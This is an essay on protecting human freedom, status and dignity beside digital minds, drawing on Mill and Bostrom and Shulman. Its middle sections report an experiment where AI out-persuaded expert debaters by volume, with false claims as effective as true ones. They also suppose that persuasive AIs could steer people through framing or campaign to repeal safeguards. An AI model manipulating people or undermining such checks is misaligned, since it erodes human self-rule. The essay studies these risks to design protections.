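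Some of Mill's contemporaries wanted to suppress polygamy among the Mormons in Utah. Mill strongly disapproved of polygamy, but he thought outsiders should leave the Mormons alone as long as they attacked nobody and allowed "perfect freedom of departure", and as long as those who suffered had not asked for help. He counted the women's choice to marry as voluntary, though he knew custom had taught them to think marriage the one thing they needed. This is a weak point in his argument, and the argument is weaker still for children, who cannot leave on their own and may not know that another life is possible.

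For a right to leave to work, every child would therefore need enough schooling to live elsewhere and a way of calling for help that parents could not block. Anyone who left would also need somewhere to go. Under rules like Moravec's, some departures from Earth are final, and someone who left that way would lose everyone she knew. She would need money too, and at a payout of 3% a year, an income of $10,000 requires a holding of about $333,000. An 18-year-old who leaves starts with nothing if the community owns its members' holdings jointly, but she keeps her share if each member owns her own and nobody can sell it. So a society that wants to protect dissenters should give the human share to individuals, not communities.

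Suppose 60% of eight billion humans vote to sell the human share for some overwhelming pleasure that digital minds can supply. The other 3.2 billion would lose their protection against their will, as would everyone born later. Mill's harm principle is therefore enough to rule out the sale, even if all the voters in the majority understand perfectly what they are selling.

If all humans agreed to sell the human share, the case would resemble Mill's example of a man who sells himself into slavery. Mill thought the law should not enforce such a contract, because it destroys the freedom that was the reason for letting the man choose. He argued that the principle of freedom cannot require that someone be "free not to be free". Courts that follow Mill let the man work for nothing but don't hold him to it if he changes his mind. Digital minds could likewise let humans reclaim their share whenever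 they wanted.

This is gentler than overriding the vote, but it could also go wrong. Humans might have good reasons to change their protections, for example if the original rules gave the share to the wrong people, and minds that refused every amendment would be ruling humans for the humans' own good. Humans could avoid this by setting out in advance the conditions for a valid change. The minds would then be enforcing a rule humans had chosen, even when a later vote went against it.

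### Advice that nobody can afford to ignore

Digital minds would rarely need to override people who always followed their advice. Suppose a person choosing between two options picks the one that suits her better 70% of the time, while her digital adviser picks it 99% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, she is right only about 2% of the time when they disagree. It is therefore sensible for her to follow the adviser every time, even on the questions that matter most to her. The adviser would then decide how she lives, though nobody had forced her to obey it. She would also lose practice at judging, so she would be less able to notice if the advice got worse.

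*On Liberty* suggests that the adviser can't replace all of a person's own choices, since some, such as whom to marry or what to believe, are good partly because she made them herself. An adviser that understood her well would leave more of those choices to her, but the adviser would decide which ones.

Even an adviser that tried to stay neutral would influence the person it advised. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised the "nudge", point out that any way of presenting options makes some choices more likely. A cafeteria, for example, has to put some food at eye level. A human manager does not know exactly what each layout will lead people to eat, but a mind that could predict a person's choice from the order of a list would be choosing for her whenever it wrote one. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that advertising and social media algorithms already threaten republican freedom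 in a related way, because they can influence people's thought and behaviour without their noticing, and those people have little power over them.

### How persuasive AI already is

Digital minds would sometimes have aims of their own, and might then try to change people's minds. The best evidence on how well current AI can do this comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who argued for it. Afterwards they rated the position again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human.

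Some of the human persuaders had come top in a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows each group's effect relative to a non-political chat.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
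| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13 |

None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's average. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, talking to the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by about 7 pence.

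The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and people could barely tell when their partner's claims were inaccurate.

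The effects had mostly faded when the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, the latter too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

All the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about questions they may not have felt strongly about, so the results may not carry over to a decision such as selling one's protections. But the study probably understates the danger in other ways. The AI systems it used were on sale in 2025 and 2026, and future minds could be much better at choosing which claims to make. A digital assistant could also talk to someone every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

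### Safeguards that leave the decision with humans

Bostrom and Shulman think powerful AIs might find it easy to persuade humans, and they suggest several protections that differ in who makes the decision.

**Limits on the persuader** don't reduce the listener's freedom if she can lift them. In the experiment, a cap on message length and speed eliminated the AI's advantage over coached debaters, though an AI as persuasive as a champion debater could still have great influence if it talked to everyone. A cap would also slow useful explanations, so it should apply to messages people did not ask for, and they should be able to waive it for advice they want. Mill gives some support to a stricter rule for persuaders with a stake in the outcome. He saw considerable force in the case for shielding people from those who profit by tempting them, such as the keepers of gambling houses, but he would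 not say whether it justified punishing the tempters.

**Guardian AIs** would help people evaluate what other AIs tell them. The experiment suggests people need this help, since they could not spot false claims themselves. But a guardian that decided what a person was allowed to hear would have more power over her than any persuader. She keeps her self-rule only if the guardian comments without blocking anything, and if she can dismiss or replace it. Bostrom and Shulman admit that ordinary people could not easily verify that an AI is honest. They suggest that each person could rely on an authority who can check an AI's honesty, and that people could agree on a question when separately verified AIs gave the same answer. Guardians from rival makers would help in a similar way, because a person can see that two guardians disagree without understanding how either works.

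**Delayed consent** would make people confirm a major decision after a waiting period. Suppose 35% of humans favour selling their protections and the rest are opposed. In the experiment, 48% of initial opponents supported the position after talking to the AI. The same rate here would raise support to about 66%, enough to pass the sale. If the conversions then faded as much as the average effect did, support would be about 39% a few months later. The proportions might not transfer to a real vote, but they suggest a year's wait could stop decisions that people would soon regret. Mill approved of similar formalities, such as requiring signatures and witnesses for a valid contract, because they hinder fraud without forbidding anything. Waiting works only if the persuasion stops in the meantime, so the waiting period would need limits on campaigning by AI.

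**Approval by people who were not exposed** to the campaign over a change would be a further check. Digital minds might have earlier saved states that could veto the change. Biological humans have none, but a few thousand people chosen by lot could live apart from the campaign and then hear both sides at human speed. Humans would still make the decision, but the majority could no longer decide alone.

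**Bans on some changes to the mind** do take choices away. Governments, employers or religious movements might press people to accept drugs or implants that made them permanently loyal, and people changed this way might never want to reverse it. Mill's reasoning about slavery supports a ban only on changes that destroy the ability to reconsider. A complete ban on talking to stronger minds would also protect people from persuasion, but it would shut them out of most of the world's knowledge for their own good.

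Humans would need to adopt these rules before the persuasion becomes strong, and make them hard to repeal. If a simple majority could quickly abolish the waiting period, a persuasive AI would start by campaigning for that.

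## Status, meaning and dignity for a tiny human minority

A human who kept her wealth and made her own decisions could still feel badly off beside digital minds. She might dislike ranking below nearly everyone, find that nobody needs anything she does, or feel that she had lost her dignity. These complaints are separate and have different remedies. A nurse, for example, may rank low even though her patients depend on her.

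### Rank, which growth cannot supply

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch described positional goods, whose value to a person depends on having more of them than others do, or on ranking higher. One person in a crowd sees better by standing on tiptoe, but if everyone does it, nobody sees better. Shulman and Bostrom call the pleasure people take in relative status "structurally scarce". In *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want the longest yacht in the world. No amount of economic growth can satisfy both.

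The compromise policy could make humans better off in almost every way except relative status. Because resources have diminishing returns, even a tiny share can benefit people greatly, but it won't satisfy someone who wants to be ahead of others.

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway studied how many people would accept less in order to have more than others. They asked 257 staff, faculty and students at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between two worlds. In the first, the respondent had twice as much as others. In the second, she had twice as much as in the first but less than everyone else. According to Harvard Magazine, 48% preferred the first world when the question was about income. In a similar survey, 33% chose higher rank when it meant earning $50,000 instead of $100,000, and 48% did when it meant earning $200,000 instead of $400,000. If that pattern continued at much higher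 incomes, rank would matter more to humans as they grew richer.

People care more about rank in some goods than in others. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, cites a Swedish survey in which people cared a lot about how their income and cars compared with other people's, but less about how their leisure and car safety compared. A human with unlimited free time and perfect health would therefore have goods that lose the least value when others are better off.

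These survey answers are about hypothetical choices. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the answers depend on how researchers structure the survey and on what respondents know, and that people's actual choices show more interest in real income. Migration supports this, since many people give up respectable positions in poor countries to do low-ranking work in rich ones.

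Studies of satisfaction give rank more weight. In 2010, the psychologists Chris Boyce, Gordon Brown and Simon Moore reported on seven years of household survey data from about 12,000 British adults. A person's income rank within a comparison group, such as people of the same age or region, predicted life satisfaction, and the amount earned added nothing to the prediction once they allowed for rank. *Domain satisfaction · Rank versus dollars*, an unsigned analysis of the US General Social Survey, finds that people's perceived income rank predicts their satisfaction with their finances better than their income does, though contented people may place themselves higher. Rank within a country also cannot explain why people in rich countries report much greater satisfaction than people in poor ones.

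### Whom humans would compare themselves with

Suppose that a fifth of a person's well-being depends on the proportion of others she outranks, and the rest on wants that wealth has almost completely satisfied. If humans own everything, an average person scores 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. Under the compromise policy she scores the same if she compares herself only with other humans. If she also compares herself with a trillion digital minds, each 80 times as rich as she is, she outranks only 0.4% of everyone and scores 0.80. That is 11% lower than if humans own everything, which puts the compromise just below the "90+%" that Shulman and Bostrom suggest.

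People mostly compare themselves with those close to them. In 2008 the economist David Card and his colleagues told a random selection of University of California employees about a website that listed everyone's salary. Those who earned less than the typical colleague in their own unit and occupation became less satisfied with their jobs, while those who earned more became no more satisfied.

Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is nearly 900,000 times the wealth of a typical American household, and few households judge their lives by it. A digital mind with 80 times a human's resources might therefore bother humans no more than a distant billionaire does. But billionaires are rare, whereas most of the neighbours, colleagues and officials a human met in a zone shared with digital minds could be digital. Humans who lived apart would find it easier to ignore digital minds, but they would lose some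 of the shared courts and neighbouring property that might protect what they own.

Advice to stop comparing incomes may not help. In *Can We Steer Income Comparison Attitudes by Information Provision?*, Shigeoka and Yamada told randomly chosen people in the US and Britain that comparing incomes might make them less happy even while their incomes rose. The message made some groups compare more, but not others.

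Status depends on ability as well as wealth. Even if unchecked copying left every human far richer than any digital mind, humans would be less able than the digital minds working for them. Losing rank in ability is the harder problem, because no division of resources can restore it.

### Chess after the engines

Chess players have lived with this problem since 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The best engines are now rated about 3,600 on their own scale, while the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The two scales are only roughly comparable, but a gap that large implies that Carlsen at his peak would score one or two points in a hundred games against a top engine.

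People kept playing chess after computers surpassed them. Chess.com passed 100 million registered accounts in 2022 and 200 million in 2025, though many are duplicates or idle. The 2024 world championship had a prize fund of $2.5 million. Players use engines to prepare, and spectators follow games with an engine's evaluation of each move, which the players cannot see. Go players may even have improved because of AI. A 2023 study of 5.8 million moves by professionals found that their decisions became better and more original after superhuman programs appeared.

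Chess survived computer engines largely because players kept competitions where only human effort counts. Tournaments ban engines, and organisers search players for hidden devices. International correspondence chess, by contrast, allows engines, and nearly every game between its top players now ends in a draw.

Not every player was content with that. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players, lost 4–1 to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later. He explained that even if he became number one, there would still be an entity that nobody could defeat.

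Chess is also a favourable test because its moves have no practical use, so engines did not replace any useful work. A surgeon whose patients all prefer a digital surgeon loses the purpose of her skill, and a league for human surgeons would not restore it because it would have no patients. Chess engines also have no careers or admirers, as far as anyone knows, while a conscious digital player could become a celebrity with human fans. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that people can enjoy striving and ranking among themselves while something far better at the activity exists, if the activity was worthwhile apart from its results.

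### When nobody needs what humans do

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, calls a society "post-instrumental" if nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton's (2024) review of the book distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which machines do the paid work, from deep redundancy, in which machines are also better at the things people now do for themselves. Tiny robots could exercise a person's muscles while she slept, and brain editing could teach her a language without study. Even parents might become redundant. The Independent quotes Bostrom's suggestion that parents could be "slightly harming" their child whenever they did the parenting themselves.

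Many people would welcome shallow redundancy. Danaher (2019) argues in *Automation and Utopia is Now Available*, a summary of his book, that work is bad for most people most of the time and that societies should hasten its end. In an interview on the Mindscape podcast (2020), he defines work as using skills in return for economic reward. A gardener who lost her wages could still garden, so ending work in this sense doesn't end the activity.

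People who are no longer needed might not want to use their free time. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time but borrowed about half as many library books as before, though they were also poor and worried. A study of Swedish lottery winners found that people who won large prizes remained more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, but most of them kept working, so they were still needed. Neither case shows how people would live if they were rich and permanently unneeded.

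Bostrom's answer to shallow redundancy is a culture that educates people for leisure, with hobbies, art, sport, nature and conversation. Deep redundancy is harder because it removes the things people need to do each day, which give their lives structure. On Clearer Thinking, he compares these needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts together.

### Chosen difficulty

The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but then she would not be playing golf. Bostrom calls the goals of such games artificial purposes. People can still pursue them in a world of superior machines because the rules can forbid help from machines.

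Danaher worries that automating everything will undermine achievement, distract and manipulate people, and make the world harder to understand. One response would be to merge with machines, which he calls the cyborg utopia. The Dublin Review of Books reports that he rejects it because it would leave people too dependent on technology and still commit them to a life of work. He prefers a virtual utopia, in which people pursue games and other projects in worlds that technology sustains. According to Vector's review of his book, *Automation and Utopia*, he thinks this would preserve human agency and allow many different ideals of the good life at once, while keeping a meaningful connection to the real world.

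Games can contain real achievement. Shulman and Bostrom cite Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas's account, in which an achievement's value depends on how well a person uses reason to reach a challenging goal through plans with many levels. A climber's ascent has this value even if a helicopter could have taken her to the top. By the same standard, digital minds could achieve far more than any human, but that would not make her achievement less valuable unless she wanted to be the first or the best.

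It is less clear that people would choose difficulty when they could avoid it. Charles Rubin raises this doubt in *Commentary on Bostrom* (The New Atlantis, 2008). He recalls that H. G. Wells imagined godlike bodies in a mechanised future, while George Orwell expected "little fat men" because machines would remove the need to be fit. Both were partly right, since more than 1.1 million people applied to run the 2026 London Marathon, while nearly two-thirds of adults in England are overweight or obese. Only a determined minority seems likely to choose difficulty unless schools, clubs and families make it normal.

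### Purposes that come from other people

An artificial purpose can feel arbitrary, so Bostrom looks for more natural ones. If a woman cares about her friend's wishes, and the friend wants her to do something herself, she has a real reason to do it, and no machine can do it for her. He admits that this case is a little contrived. A friend who invented wishes merely to keep her busy would be giving her make-work. But many ordinary obligations have the same form. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed him, gives the example of a wedding speech. A guest who let an AI write a brilliant one would have failed to do what the couple asked.

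Traditions also give people reasons to do things themselves. If robots performed a community's rituals for it, even perfectly, the community would still have let the tradition die. Bostrom calls such reasons quiet values and thinks urgent needs make them hard to see today, as daylight makes stars hard to see.

Friendship may come under more pressure than Bostrom's examples suggest. People often doubt that an artificial companion can be a true friend because it may not be conscious, but this doubt does not apply to a conscious digital mind. Such a mind could also be wittier, more patient and more attentive than any human, and it would have a claim to be treated as a friend. People do not exchange a brother for a funnier one, because they value him and their shared history, not just his company. A child who grew up with excellent digital friends might never build such a history with another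 human. Bostrom leaves open whether that would be a loss for her or only for people who think human friendship is special.

The test for each good is whether its value lies in the result or in a particular person's taking part.

| Good | Does it survive when nobody needs the person's help? |
|---|---|
| Pleasure, beauty and rest | Yes, and humans could have much more of them |
| Understanding | Yes, though others will have understood first |
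| Achievement in games, sport and crafts | Yes, where the rules exclude outside help |
| Existing friendships and family ties | Yes, because another person would not be a substitute |
| New friendships | Partly, since digital friends would compete |
| Raising one's own children | Partly, since love remains but a digital carer may do some things better |
| Promises and traditions | Yes, because only the people concerned can keep them |
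| Providing for a family, curing disease, making a discovery first | Mostly not |

Some of the surviving goods also last better than others. *Book Review*, an Astral Codex Ten essay on *Deep Utopia*, quotes Bostrom's suggestion that a person might lose interest in Shakespeare after a few decades, but could enjoy a cup of tea on her 200th birthday as much as one she drank a century earlier. In very long lives, small pleasures that stay enjoyable could matter more than great discoveries.

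### Whether a life like that has meaning

Many people care most about what is in the last row of the table. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. Hammerton reports that Bostrom accepts that life in deep utopia would fail this test, but asks why it would not be enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good. On Bostrom's own theory, a life can have meaning without producing anything good.

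Hammerton thinks this shows that at least one plausible theory allows for highly meaningful lives in utopia. But he objects that Bostrom neither defends the theory systematically against its rivals nor explains how to weigh a loss of meaning against a gain in pleasure. *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* collects similar complaints from other reviewers, one of whom wanted predictions but found a survey of possible answers. The complaint is fair, and a person who wants to make a difference may not be consoled by learning that she could admire the difference others make.

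But few people make an irreplaceable difference now. If a particular accountant had never been born, someone else would have done her clients' accounts. She is irreplaceable mainly to her friends, her children and the people she has made promises to, and these ties survive best. The loss would be hardest for people whose lives centre on a vocation, such as doctors, scientists and campaigners, and for those with few close ties.

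The shared world also differs from the solved world that Bostrom imagines, because many of its problems may remain. Some digital minds might suffer, and humans might want to help them, though other digital minds could mostly help at least as well. But humans would have a right to make some decisions themselves, such as whether to consent to a change in their own protections or whether a human community had harmed its children. If the law reserved these decisions for humans, others would need them for more than games.

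### Two ideas of dignity

Dignity can mean rank or standing, as when a duke had more of it than a shopkeeper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity* contrasts older meanings of this kind with the modern idea of a basic worth that all persons have equally and that grounds their rights. Unlike rank, this worth doesn't depend on how a person compares with others.

Waldron (2009) thinks the modern idea of dignity keeps something of the old idea of rank, and expresses "the high and equal rank of every human person". He means that the law has raised everyone's status, so that the standard is now "more like an earldom than like the status of a peasant" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*). Humans can share this rank with digital minds, since a court that hears a digital mind's complaint can still hear a human's. Humans would lose it only if the law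 stopped treating them as people with rights of their own.

Some defenders of human dignity base it on the belief that humans are the greatest kind of being on Earth. On that view, the arrival of wiser and kinder minds would end human dignity or transfer it to those minds. This would also be an odd basis for rights, since a person's claim not to be tortured does not weaken when someone more impressive comes along.

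*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) argues that beings far more capable than present humans could have dignity too, both as moral status and as personal excellence. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama had feared that denying humans a unique dignity would endanger equal dignity for all, and so perhaps the moral status of infants, disabled people or unenhanced humans. Bostrom replies that this assumes a fixed amount of moral recognition, so that giving more to some leaves less for others. Western societies have extended full status to men without property, to women and to people who are not white, and he sees no matching loss for anyone else.

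Extending moral status to digital minds need not reduce that of humans, but newcomers do dilute votes and equal payments from a fixed total. Humans could keep the same moral status and still lose most of what it now brings them. So a society that recognises digital minds needs separate rules for shares and votes, which it can justify without pretending that humans matter more.

Humans are sure to have the same worth as digital minds only if worth does not come in degrees. Immanuel Kant grounded dignity in the capacity for reason and moral agency, and held that nobody can have more or less of it (Bostrom 2008, *Dignity and Enhancement*). On this view, a digital mind that reasoned far better than a human would have the same dignity. The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks instead that moral status varies with psychological capacities. If he is right, Shulman and Bostrom point out, some digital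 minds could be "super-patients", whose interest in avoiding a pain would count for more than a human's interest in avoiding the same pain.

People who use Kagan's kind of reasoning to rank themselves above cattle would find it hard to object if a digital mind used the same reasoning to rank itself above them. Kant's view avoids that result, but Bostrom notes that it leaves out small children and some people with intellectual disabilities. A lower threshold, such as the ability to feel and to care about one's own life, would include them and probably many animals. Humans who want a dignity that superior minds could not outrank may therefore have to extend it to beings they now treat as inferior.

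A second worry about status is that the stronger group might use its superiority as an excuse for violence. George Annas and two colleagues, all scholars of law and bioethics, predicted that posthumans would see ordinary humans as savages fit for slavery or slaughter. Bostrom answers that the tallest 90% of people could already gang up on the shortest 10% and never do. He also expects a continuum of more and less enhanced people, not two species. These answers work less well for a small biological minority beside a vast digital majority, unless emulated and enhanced people fill the gap between them.

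### Composure without power

Bostrom's 2008 essay considers another kind of dignity, a quality of composure, restraint and inner calm, which he takes from the philosopher Aurel Kolnai. Some people have more of it than others, and Kolnai also found it in cats, elephants and the high plains of Castile. It does not require superior ability, though Bostrom thinks enhancement could increase it, for instance by improving self-control.

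Rubin objects that Kolnai would have rejected this use of his work. For Kolnai, true dignity arises from how people come to terms with things they did not choose or make. Beings who could change themselves and their world at will would have nothing to endure. Rubin suggests that they could at best play "dignity games", performing an old virtue for a superintelligent audience.

His objection is weaker against humans under the compromise policy than against Bostrom's posthumans. These humans could not remake everything at will, because they would live beside minds they could not command. A person who accepted that fact without flattering those minds, resenting them or giving up her own projects would show the composure that Kolnai admired. The audience is a danger, though, because human life would lose this quality if people turned it into a show to keep wealthier spectators interested.

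### White rhinos and the Royal Family

Shulman and Bostrom offer four precedents for supporting a costly human minority: support for the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. These show that unequal spending can be permissible, and Shulman and Bostrom add that the case is stronger if the digital minds endorse the arrangement. The cost can also be small. Britain's grant to the monarchy in 2025–26 was about £132 million, or £1.90 per resident. That is roughly 0.004% of national output, nearly half the share that the compromise policy would give to all humans.

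But support that is permitted rather than required can be withdrawn. In 1900, France and Switzerland were almost the only republics in Europe, but today only ten hereditary monarchies remain there. Britain's monarchy survived partly by giving up power, and no monarch has refused to approve a bill since 1708. The royal family keeps its palaces as long as Parliament supports the arrangement. Its members can at least leave, as Prince Harry did in 2020 when he gave up royal duties and moved to California.

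Southern white rhinos have even less say over their lives. Fewer than a hundred remained around 1900, and conservation has raised their number to more than 15,000. Their keepers decide where they live and which of them breed, and often saw off their horns to deter poachers. South Africa also lets hunters pay to shoot some of them, which helps pay for keeping the rest. Conservation protects the species, and individual animals only incidentally. Digital minds that valued humans for their rarity might be satisfied with 15,000 humans, or about one for every 530,000 people now alive.

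The elderly and disabled are better precedents because their claim to support does not depend on charm or rarity. They are citizens who vote, sue and campaign, and disabled activists have long demanded "nothing about us without us". Taxpayers who grew tired of paying for their support would still wrong them by cutting it off. Younger workers also have a reason to support the elderly that digital minds would lack, because they expect to grow old themselves, while the closest thing digital minds could expect is to become obsolete.

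The four examples rest on different grounds, and only the claims of people with needs and rights create something like a duty. If humans relied on the other two examples, they would be admitting that their place depended on others finding them picturesque.

### Arrangements that could help

Bostrom said that "the goal is full unemployment" and that people would need new bases for their self-worth and dignity (Al-Sibai, 2025, *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*). Some of those bases would need institutions.

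Human-only competitions and clubs would protect rank and achievement, as tournament rules do in chess. Such restrictions are easy to defend when the activity would lose its point without them and digital minds lose little by staying out. A human-only chess league meets both conditions, while a rule that kept digital minds out of every well-paid profession would not. Small communities would also provide more places at the top. If eight billion people lived in villages of 150, and each village honoured its best performer in twenty pursuits, there would be about a billion such places, enough for one person in eight. The average rank in each pursuit would stay the same, but people could focus on the one they were good at.

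People who still hated being outclassed could have the option to enhance themselves or upload. The option matters even to those who never use it, since someone who stays human by choice has less reason to feel trapped. But humans who enhanced themselves to gain rank would gain none if digital minds improved at the same rate. Shulman and Bostrom also warn that radical changes to a human mind could destroy its personal identity.

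The option to leave would also change the lives of those who stayed. If 1% of biological humans left each year and births only replaced deaths, 37% would remain after a century and 5% after three centuries. The most ambitious might go first, and those who stayed would then lose many of their best players, teachers and leaders. Moravec's rule that those who leave lose their right to live on Earth would make this worse. Allowing them to visit, keep their friends and perhaps return would reduce the loss and make the decision easier.

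Making real decisions is the best remedy for feeling unneeded, but the decisions have to be local. If world panels of 1,000 people, chosen by lot, decided a hundred questions a year, a person's chance of serving during eighty years of adult life would be about one in a thousand. In a town with 5,000 adults that filled ten panels of 25 each year, each adult would serve about once every twenty years. The panels could decide how the town used its land and its part of the human share, or which digital services it admitted.

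These powers would mean little if digital guardians quietly corrected every mistake. Pupils soon stop caring about a school council when the head teacher reverses any vote she thinks unwise. Humans would need the right to choose a worse school, an uglier bridge or a less efficient farm, and to keep it until they changed their minds.
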